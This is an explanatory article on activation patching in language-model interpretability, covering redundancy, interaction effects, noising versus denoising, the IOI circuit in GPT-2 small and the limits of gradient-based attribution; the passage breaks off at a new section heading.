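# Redundancy, interaction effects and non-additive contributions in patching experiments

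## What does a patching experiment measure, and what is an interaction?

Activation patching is a technique for locating the parts of a neural network that produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the internal activity of one part with the activity that part had on another input, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what computations a trained network carries out. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis, and much of the work using it is on language models.

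Each such experiment gives one number for one part. These numbers can't always be read as shares of the behaviour, because shares should add up to the whole and these often do not. Removing two parts together can have a large effect even when removing either one alone has little. When each part looks indispensable on its own, removing both may do hardly more damage than removing one. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is an interaction.

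### Components and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the first stage, several attention heads run in parallel, moving information between positions in the text. Each head computes a weight for every token up to the current one and copies transformed information from those tokens to the current position in proportion to the weights. The head is said to "attend" to the tokens with high weights. The second stage, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately.

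Heads and MLP layers communicate through a running total at each position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each head and MLP layer reads from the total, computes something, and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the total into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In what follows, a component is any part of the model that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or an expert (one of several alternative MLPs to which some models route tokens).

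If only a linear readout followed the components, their effects would add exactly. Removing head A would subtract A's term from the sum, whether or not head B had also been removed. But later components also read the sum, and they respond to it nonlinearly. Neurons pass their input through a curved function, layer normalisation rescales the whole stream before each component reads it, and attention weights come from a softmax, which saturates. Suppose a later head chooses between two tokens, and A and B each add 4 to its score for the right one. The right token gets a weight of 0.9997 with both heads, 0.98 with only one, and 0.5, or no preference, with neither. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the weight by less than 0.02, while removing both lowers it by about 0.5.

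### One sentence, several runs

Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the natural next word, than to "John". In the clean run, the experimenter feeds the model this sentence and stores the activations of its components. The corrupted run uses a sentence that differs in the one detail under study. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, which here gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and makes "John" the right answer. Both sentences are in English, describe a gift and call for a name, so the parts of the model that handle these features should behave much the same in the two runs, while the computation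 that picks the name differs.

A patched run mixes the two. In denoising, the model processes the corrupted sentence with one component's clean activation put in, and the experimenter looks for a return of "Mary". Noising goes the other way: the model processes the clean sentence with one corrupted activation, and the experimenter looks for the loss of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, insist that these are not mirror images. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, noising whether it is necessary to maintain it. In both cases everything downstream of the patch recomputes, so the measured effect includes whatever later components do in response to the change. (A variant with the name path patching confines the change to chosen routes through the network.)

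Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zero, an average, or a value from another input, the last of which amounts to noising. Overwriting with zero may disrupt later components that depend on the usual level of what they read, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They instead averaged over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This average preserves what is constant across the sentences, such as the position of a name, but erases which name it is. Because no name occurs twice in these sentences, it also erases the fact that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

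The experimenter still needs to score the output, usually by the logit difference, which for this sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of the same type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability still averaged only 49%, because many other words could follow.

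Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that promotes names in general. The logit difference is also useful because logits are a linear readout of the residual stream, apart from the last normalisation. A component that writes directly to the output therefore adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components have written. Probabilities are not additive in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising a logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting level. The choice of score can therefore introduce interactions, though the logit difference at least does not add one at the final step.

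Zhang and Nanda express a denoising effect as a fraction of the distance between the two runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The normalized score is 0 when the patch restores nothing and 1 when it restores everything. If the clean run scores 3.5 and the corrupted run scores −3.5, a patched run that scores 0 has a normalized score of one half. The patch may have partly restored the model's behavior, or it may have destroyed the model's preference for either name, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

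### Effects of sets, and the interaction of a pair

Two quantities extend all this from single components to sets. The value function v(S) is the output score when only the components in S are intact and all the others under study are ablated. The joint effect e(S) is the drop in the score when the components in S are ablated together and the rest are intact:

e(S) = v(all) − v(all except S)

"All" means all the components under study, which need not be the whole network. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and let the MLP layers run as usual. For their final set of heads, v is 3.10, compared with 3.56 for v(all). Both quantities also depend on the sentences, the score and the type of ablation, so a value of e(S) means little without these details.

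Effects are additive when e(S) equals the sum of the single effects of the members of S. This sometimes holds approximately. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues inverted two signals that a group of four heads passes on about the repeated name, its position in the sentence and its identity. Inverting the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a drop of 4.54. Inverting the identity signal alone lowered it to 1.77, a drop of 1.78. If the effects were additive, inverting both would lower it by 6.32, and the measured drop was 6.71. The parts here are signals rather than components, but the arithmetic is the same. The result shows that a network full of nonlinear functions can still behave almost additively over a particular change.

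For two components A and B, the ablation interaction is the departure from additivity:

e(A,B) − e(A) − e(B)

The interaction is positive when the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single effects and negative when it falls short. The opposite convention is also natural, because starting from v and measuring what A and B contribute together beyond their separate contributions to the full model gives the same number with its sign reversed. From here on, a positive ablation interaction means extra damage.

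*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention for pairs and gives a small example from a real model. Its prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 41. The score is the mean logit of the endings above 41 minus the mean logit of the endings up to 41. Ablating MLP1 (layers are numbered from zero) lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. The sum is 0.891, but ablating both lowers the score by 1.107, so the interaction is +0.216. Ablating MLP1 therefore lowers the score by 0.374 when MLP2 is intact and by 0.590 when MLP2 is already ablated. MLP0 and MLP1 have an interaction of −0.286, because MLP1 takes part of its input from MLP0 and contributes less when MLP0 is already ablated.

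Two idealised arrangements produce these signs. In causal redundancy, either component alone is enough, so removing one has no effect, removing both has an effect of d, the full value of the behaviour, and the interaction is +d. In serial dependence, one component works only through or with the other, so removing either or both has an effect of d, and the interaction is −d. Inferring the arrangement from the sign is risky, because a positive interaction can also arise without redundancy, when one component does harm only when the other is present.

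### The IOI circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, and the best-known one in a language model is the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), divided into seven groups. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero.

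| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
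| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as well, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little to the answer normally; take over when the name movers are ablated |

Together, the first five groups find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. (The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.) The evidence for the last step is good. Name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and in a test of copying, the input name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues list several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they did not have time to make.

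Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers reduce the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later found that one of these heads, 10.7, attends to tokens the model is already predicting and makes them less likely. This behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because they knocked out all three name movers at once. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, while the other four attend partly or mainly to the wrong name.

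GPT-2 small is an old model with only 117 million parameters, and even in 2022 Wang and colleagues placed it orders of magnitude below the state of the art. IOI nevertheless remains among the most studied tasks in the field, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition in finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the IOI circuit is particularly useful for studying interactions because its discoverers ablated heads in groups as well as singly, so the labels give an independent standard for checking a measure of interaction. They also warn that researchers cannot assume heads will divide so neatly into groups in other models and tasks.

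### From a ranking to a set

Exploratory patching usually goes through a model one component at a time. Researchers then use the resulting ranking to draw conclusions about a set of components. Arad and colleagues describe the typical search for a circuit as scoring every component or connection and then selecting a subset. The benchmark behind their competition, *MIB* (2025), mostly builds a circuit of n connections by taking the n with the highest scores.

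Studies of attention heads often work similarly, though their scores need not come from patching. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads individually for two mechanisms that help a model learn from examples in its prompt, then ablates the top-scoring heads for each mechanism together. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) sets the top k heads to zero, for every k up to half the heads in the model, and compares the damage with that from zeroing k random heads.

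The joint damage in such an experiment measures e(S) directly, without assuming additivity, but choosing S by ranking single scores does assume it. Beating random sets shows that the ranking is better than chance. A different set of the same size might still do far more damage if its members cover for one another, and such a set can't be found by ranking single scores. The joint damage also doesn't show how much each head contributes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) already warned that once heads can interact with MLP layers, the effect of an ablation depends in a complicated way on which heads are removed and is no longer a sum of their contributions. In the IOI circuit, adding up single effects greatly underestimates the joint effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports single effects that sum to 0.67 for the eleven name movers and backups, while ablating all eleven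 together has an effect of 1.30.

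## Why does patching one component at a time miss some of the computation?

An example with two components is enough to show how measuring the effect of one component at a time can mislead. Suppose components A and B don't feed into each other, and each carries either its clean or its corrupted activation. The output score is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an OR model, the score is 1 if at least one component is clean. In an AND model, it is 1 only if both are clean. In a sum model, each clean component adds one half to the score.

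### OR, AND and a plain sum

| Model | Drop from noising one | Rise from denoising one | Effect of patching both | Ablation interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The OR model is a case of causal redundancy, so noising gives two zeros, exactly as if neither component had anything to do with the task. Denoising gives two zeros in the AND model, because one clean component is useless while the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend noising for AND and denoising for OR, but an experimenter exploring a new circuit doesn't know which one is there. (Work on circuit discovery uses the same three cases as gate types: AND, OR and ADDER.)

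Even denoising, which finds both components of the OR model, overstates their combined effect. It gives 1 for A and 1 for B, which add up to 2, but the total effect is only 1. Two independent components that each contribute 1 would give the same results when patched separately. Patching both together distinguishes the two cases, because it gives 1 for the OR model and 2 for the independent components.

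With only two components, the two kinds of single effect are also linked. Denoising A moves the score from v(neither) to v(A), and noising B moves it from v(both) to v(A), so

(rise from denoising A) + (drop from noising B) = v(both) − v(neither) = e(A,B)

Someone who has tried both noising and denoising can therefore work out the joint effect without measuring it. This stops working with more components. Suppose there are four, and the behaviour needs either both A and B or both C and D. Noising any one component leaves the other pair working, and denoising any one completes neither pair, so all eight single-component experiments show no effect. The difference between the clean and corrupted runs still shows that something carries the behaviour, but joint patches are needed to identify it.

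Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example using the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a prediction of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, whose clean activation already includes the result of everything before it. Restoring the head alone has no effect on the prediction, because the neuron also needs "Peace".

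Something close to the OR model exists in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers and tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. They scored each subset by KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's and is 0 when nothing has changed.

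With all six neurons active, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, kept the divergence down to 0.68 when it was the only one left, but removing only that neuron had almost no effect. Removing the layer-5 neuron as well raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. The rest of the model can't replace the whole group, so when one neuron is removed, the other five must be compensating for it.

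### Two rocks and one bottle

Noising is a counterfactual test of whether the output would still have come about without a given component. Philosophers have long used the same test for causes in general. The best-known version is David Lewis's 1973 theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised the theory, partly because of doubts about how it handled one kind of redundancy. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has adopted the test along with its known problems.

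Overdetermination is one case where the counterfactual test fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If either of them hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the test neither throw caused the break. In preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's passes through the empty air where it stood. Suzy's throw is plainly the cause, but the bottle would have broken without it. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis reserves "overdetermination" for symmetrical redundancy and calls the asymmetrical kind "preemption".

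As an example of overdetermination in a network, Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. If that component's response levels off, either neuron alone may be enough on a narrow set of prompts, even though the two function differently on other prompts. Testing more varied prompts could distinguish their roles.

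Mueller's example of preemption is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the original component but not the backup. This is true only if the backup replaces the original incompletely. If the replacement is perfect, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so single ablation finds neither. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant component.

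Both kinds of redundancy produce the OR row of the table. Yablo makes the same point about the rocks in *De Facto Dependence*. The window breaks if either friend throws and survives if neither does, so the two throws seem counterfactually equivalent. A joint ablation can therefore show that a pair of components matters without showing which one helped produce the answer in the intact model. Finding that out requires looking at what each component wrote during the clean run. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* separates dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, from production, where the cause helps bring the effect about. Patching measures dependence. A name mover that writes "Mary" to the output helps produce the answer even if a backup would have written it otherwise.

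### A boulder and a hiker

Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder. But survival did not depend on the boulder, because the boulder caused both the danger and the ducking that averted it.

Component A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, even though patching A barely changes the output. This can happen when A also triggers something that cancels B's contribution. Mueller expects A's effect on B to carry through to the output mainly where everything passes through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream. Individual heads and neurons are rarely bottlenecks because there are so many routes around them.

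Mueller gives an example of computation missed in this way in Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this behaviour contained a layer-3 feature (a direction in the model's activations with a recognisable meaning) that promotes the next item in a sequence. The feature had no inputs in the circuit because the search had kept only what affected the final output. When Mueller searched instead for what affected the feature's own activation, he found detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

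These parts explain how the model recognises a sequence. But searching this way for every intermediate value would make the circuit enormous, and some of what the search finds may be incidental. Mueller also found features for numbered citations, possibly just because the prompts contained many such citations. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local dependencies and filtering them with more varied data.

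### Gradients have the same blind spot

Patching every component separately takes one run of the model per component. Attribution patching approximates the results with less computation by multiplying the change in each component's activation by the gradient, which is the slope of the output score with respect to that activation. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times. The method treats the model as linear and changes one activation at a time, so it leaves out interactions between components.

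In the toy models, let A and B be 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. The OR model is then A + B − AB, and its slope with respect to A is 1 − B, which is zero in the clean run. The AND model is AB, and its slope with respect to A is B, which is zero in the corrupted run. In both cases the gradient exactly matches the result of patching A alone, which is zero for noising OR and for denoising AND.

Saturation makes gradient estimates less accurate than single patching. In the earlier softmax example, where A and B each add 4 to the right token's score, noising A lowers that token's weight by 0.018. With both heads intact, the slope is only about 0.00034 per unit of score, so the gradient estimate for A is 0.0013, about one-thirteenth of the measured drop. In the corrupted run, the slope is 0.25, so the estimate is 1.0, about twice the true effect of denoising A.

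Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, prove that the same thing happens inside a single attention head. If s is a position's attention weight and g is how strongly the output responds to that weight, the slope with respect to the score that position j has before the softmax is

s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

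The slope vanishes when all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same thing. In an example from Edin and colleagues, three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the first position moves its weight to the second, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both are removed. They found cases like this in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose for identifying these cases, but in the cases they identified, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

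To fix this, they flatten the attention weights when computing the gradient, which brings it closer to the joint effect. They also point out that the joint effect is the right target only if the change of interest would affect all the redundant positions at once.

Other corrections instead improve the estimated effect of patching a single component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching misses important components and proposed a fix for each. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component and correct for the curvature they cause. But patching several components together adds a cross term for every pair, and Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because the computation required grows with the square of the number of components. A perfect correction of this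 kind would make the gradient estimate match the result of patching one component at a time, which is still zero for each half of an OR.

Nanda suspects that attribution patching may flag backup heads that a full patch would miss, because these heads respond in a strongly nonlinear way partway through the change, even if their response cancels out by the end.

### High gradients and redundant heads

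Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compares ablation with a different gradient measure, the slope of the loss with respect to a component's weights rather than its activation. People often use the size of this gradient to decide what to prune. Ye trained very small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model has four layers of four heads, or 20 components counting the MLP layers. Ye measures a component's causal importance by replacing its output with its average output and recording how much accuracy the model loses.

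The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal, across nine random seeds (separately trained models), and 0.27 for sorting, across ten. Correlations for individual sorting models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. The components whose importance the gradient overestimated in the sorting models were mostly in layer 1. Ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8.

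The joint drop is 14 times the average single drop. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single results predict, but an additive prediction would use the sum of the single drops, not their average. Ye counts 35 overvalued heads in the ten sorting models. If the joint runs removed all of them, the single drops would sum to about 11 points per model, and the joint drop would be about four times that. This is still a large interaction, though its size varies a lot between models. In one model, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, and the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14 points.

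Part of the effect may come from how Ye scores answers. An answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right, so one ablation can bring a model close to an error without lowering accuracy, and a second can then cause the error.

The gradient may also not have overvalued these components at all. Ye compared it with single ablation, which underestimates the importance of redundant components. On sorting, ablating the two most overvalued components in each model lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most undervalued. The first group's large gradients therefore correctly indicated that it mattered, but this doesn't show that they reflected redundancy, because gradients were larger in early layers anyway (0.172 in layer 1 against 0.052 in layer 3). Ye offers redundancy as a hypothesis for the mismatch and leaves open whether the pattern appears in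 pretrained language models.

### How often single patching is good enough

Complete redundancy is an extreme case. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are roughly additive in logits and that backup is usually partial. They cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An important component would then still show 30% of its effect, which is often enough to notice. GPT-2 may also be unusually redundant. Nanda believes it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. He says redundancy seems to persist to a lesser degree in models trained without dropout.

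Whether a partial effect is visible depends on the score. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, gave vision-language models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. Ablating a small group of heads made the models answer with the colour in the picture. Of the answers that this group ablation flipped in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, 85.5% could not be flipped by ablating any single head. Counting flipped answers would make most of these heads look unimportant. But single ablations still shifted the margin between the two colours' logits by 0.2 to 1.7, so a continuous score detected their effects.

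The effects of removing single components often add up to the joint effect when the components are largely unrelated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found approximate additivity for a random set of heads as large as the group of name movers and backups. *Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed the second pass from three layers at a time. The joint damage was 96% to 103% of the summed single effects when the three layers were spaced apart, but only 15% to 33% when they were adjacent. For adjacent layers, the sum therefore overstated the damage by a factor of three to seven.

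Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues have since found come close to a demonstration. In the same model, removing one neuron from a group that copies words from earlier in the text raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating one neuron at a time would find that neuron but miss all of the six. This supports Mueller's objection to accepting a few missed components to save compute. He objected because the search will keep missing the same kinds of behaviour if some kinds are more redundant than others.

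## How do interactions enter the score of a single component?

Noising and denoising gave different scores for the same component in the OR and AND models, and equal scores in the sum model. The two scores also differ in real networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for any attention head or MLP layer in a transformer, the gap between them is an interaction between that component and the rest of the computation. Therefore, even when an experimenter patches only one head, its score depends on the state of the others.

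### Four runs

The clean prompt is a and the corrupted prompt is a′. M(a) and M(a′) are the activations of component M on the two prompts, and Y is the output score, for example the logit difference. The argument uses four runs.

| Score of the run | Prompt | Activation of M |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | clean | clean |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | clean | corrupted (noising) |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | corrupted | clean (denoising) |
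| Y(a′) | corrupted | corrupted |

The noising score is the natural indirect effect (NIE), and the denoising score is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both measure what M's clean activation adds to the score. They differ in what the rest of the model is processing at the time, which is the clean prompt for the NIE and the corrupted prompt for the PIE. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction, INT:

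INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So the noising score is PIE + INT. The total difference between the clean and corrupted runs is PIE + INT + PDE. PDE, the pure direct effect, is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the effect of changing the prompt while M keeps its corrupted activation.

INT has the opposite sign to the ablation interaction. In the OR model, noising A has an effect of 0 and denoising A has an effect of 1, so INT is −1, while the ablation interaction of A and B is +1. In the AND model, INT is +1 and the ablation interaction is −1. The reversal holds in general. If B stands for every path from the prompt to the output that bypasses M, then corrupting M and B together turns the clean run into the corrupted one, and e(M,B) − e(M) − e(B) equals −INT. Backup therefore makes INT negative, and dependence on other components makes it positive.

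The names come from research on medical treatments, and they are misleading. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find the indirect effect of the drug through aspirin, Pearl withholds the drug and gives each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The equivalent in a network is denoising, which runs a corrupted prompt with one clean activation. Pearl's natural indirect effect is therefore the PIE above, and the NIE above is what epidemiologists call the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, a follow-up with the same first author, explain this mismatch in a footnote and keep the clashing names to distinguish the two directions of patching.

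The experiment is mostly impossible with patients, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated person would have taken under treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that networks avoid this problem because an experimenter can compute any of the four runs on the same input. They changed prompts such as "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how far GPT-2 moved from "she" towards "he". The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. Their direct and indirect effects correspond to the PDE and the PIE, so INT must have been small in that setting.

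### Every component has a bypass

When a single component is patched, its output can interact with the signal that bypasses it. In a transformer, the residual stream provides a bypass for every component, because each head and MLP layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it. For a head, the bypass is the stream that enters its layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, it is the stream that the MLP reads. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum of the component's output and the bypass.

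Sometimes the whole effect comes from the two routes acting together. Pearl and Mackenzie's example, as retold in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, is a drug that activates certain proteins and then combines with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, even though patients recover. As in the AND model, INT accounts for all of the total effect.

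Patching a large enough unit removes the bypass. If an experimenter replaces the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, noising turns the rest of the clean run into the corrupted run, and denoising does the reverse. Both scores then equal the total effect, and INT is zero. But this is true at every layer, so the result doesn't help locate the effect.

### INT as curvature

Let Ψ be the function that takes the residual stream just after M has written to it and returns the output score. Going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes M's contribution to the stream by a vector δ_M and the bypass's contribution by a vector δ_B. Starting from the corrupted stream z′, the four runs put the stream at z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B. These are the corners of a parallelogram. The denoising score is the change in Ψ along one side, and the noising score is the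 change along the opposite side. If Ψ rises at a constant slope over the parallelogram, the two changes are the same. If the slope varies, they usually differ, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive by how much:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The proof consists of writing each score as an integral of the slope in the δ_M direction, and then the difference between the two slopes as an integral in the δ_B direction. As a quick check, the OR model's score is A + B − AB. Its mixed second derivative with respect to A and B is −1 everywhere, and both changes equal 1, so INT is −1.

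The formula leads to an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The last factor is the largest curvature anywhere on the parallelogram. INT is zero if either M's activation or what the bypass carries is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is the sum of a function of M's change and a function of the bypass's change, as it is when Ψ has constant slope.

Components near the end of the model come close to meeting this condition when the score is the logit difference, because little nonlinear computation follows them. Three heads of the IOI circuit are in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small, with only one MLP layer and the final normalisation between them and the readout. Their INT values are 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021. For the three name movers, which are in layers 9 and 10, INT ranges from −0.44 to −2.28.

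The size of INT varies widely in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found it near zero in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, which turns short hand-written programs into the weights of a transformer. In trained language models, they compared how the two scores rank components. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the model has to choose the verb form that fits the subject, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the direction of patching hardly matters. The correlation was 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the Greater-Than task, the one about the years of a war. With correlations that low, a component's rank on one score is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

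Effects may not add up even when the correlation is high or INT is zero for every component. In the earlier example, where the behaviour needs either both A and B or both C and D, NIE, PIE and INT are zero for all four components, although the behaviour depends entirely on them. INT compares a component's effect only in the fully clean and fully corrupted contexts, so it can't detect interactions that appear only when some components are clean and others are corrupted.

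### The same circuit under two scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean partner but three unrelated names. The table gives the scores of some heads in the published circuit, in units of logit difference, with their ranks out of 144.

| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
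|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
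| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring the clean output of name mover 9.9 improves performance by 2.575 in a model that is otherwise processing the wrong names. Losing that output in the intact model reduces performance by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Noising head 9.6 improves the model's answer slightly, so the head ranks third from the bottom, above only the two negative name movers. From noising scores alone, a researcher would conclude that 9.6 works against the right answer, although Wang and colleagues found that it attends to the right name and copies it. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also drop, from ranks between 4 and 12 under denoising to ranks between 15 and 128 under noising.

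The heads early in the circuit show the reverse pattern. They contribute almost nothing on their own to a corrupted run but a good deal to a clean one, so nearly all of their noising score is INT. Summing the scores within a group doesn't give the effect of patching the whole group, but it shows how much the two methods differ. The three name movers total 4.48 by denoising and 0.20 by noising, while the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads total −0.13 and 3.42. Denoising assigns most of the credit to the end of the circuit, where the name is written out, while noising assigns it to the earlier stages that work out which name to write.

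The negative name movers form a third pattern, with a negative PIE and a positive INT. They lower the score in either context, though less in the clean one. The early heads also have a positive INT, so the PIE is needed to distinguish a helpful head that depends on its context from a harmful head whose context reduces the harm. All these figures are averages, and results vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs is larger than the average.

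### Does denoising cure the problem?

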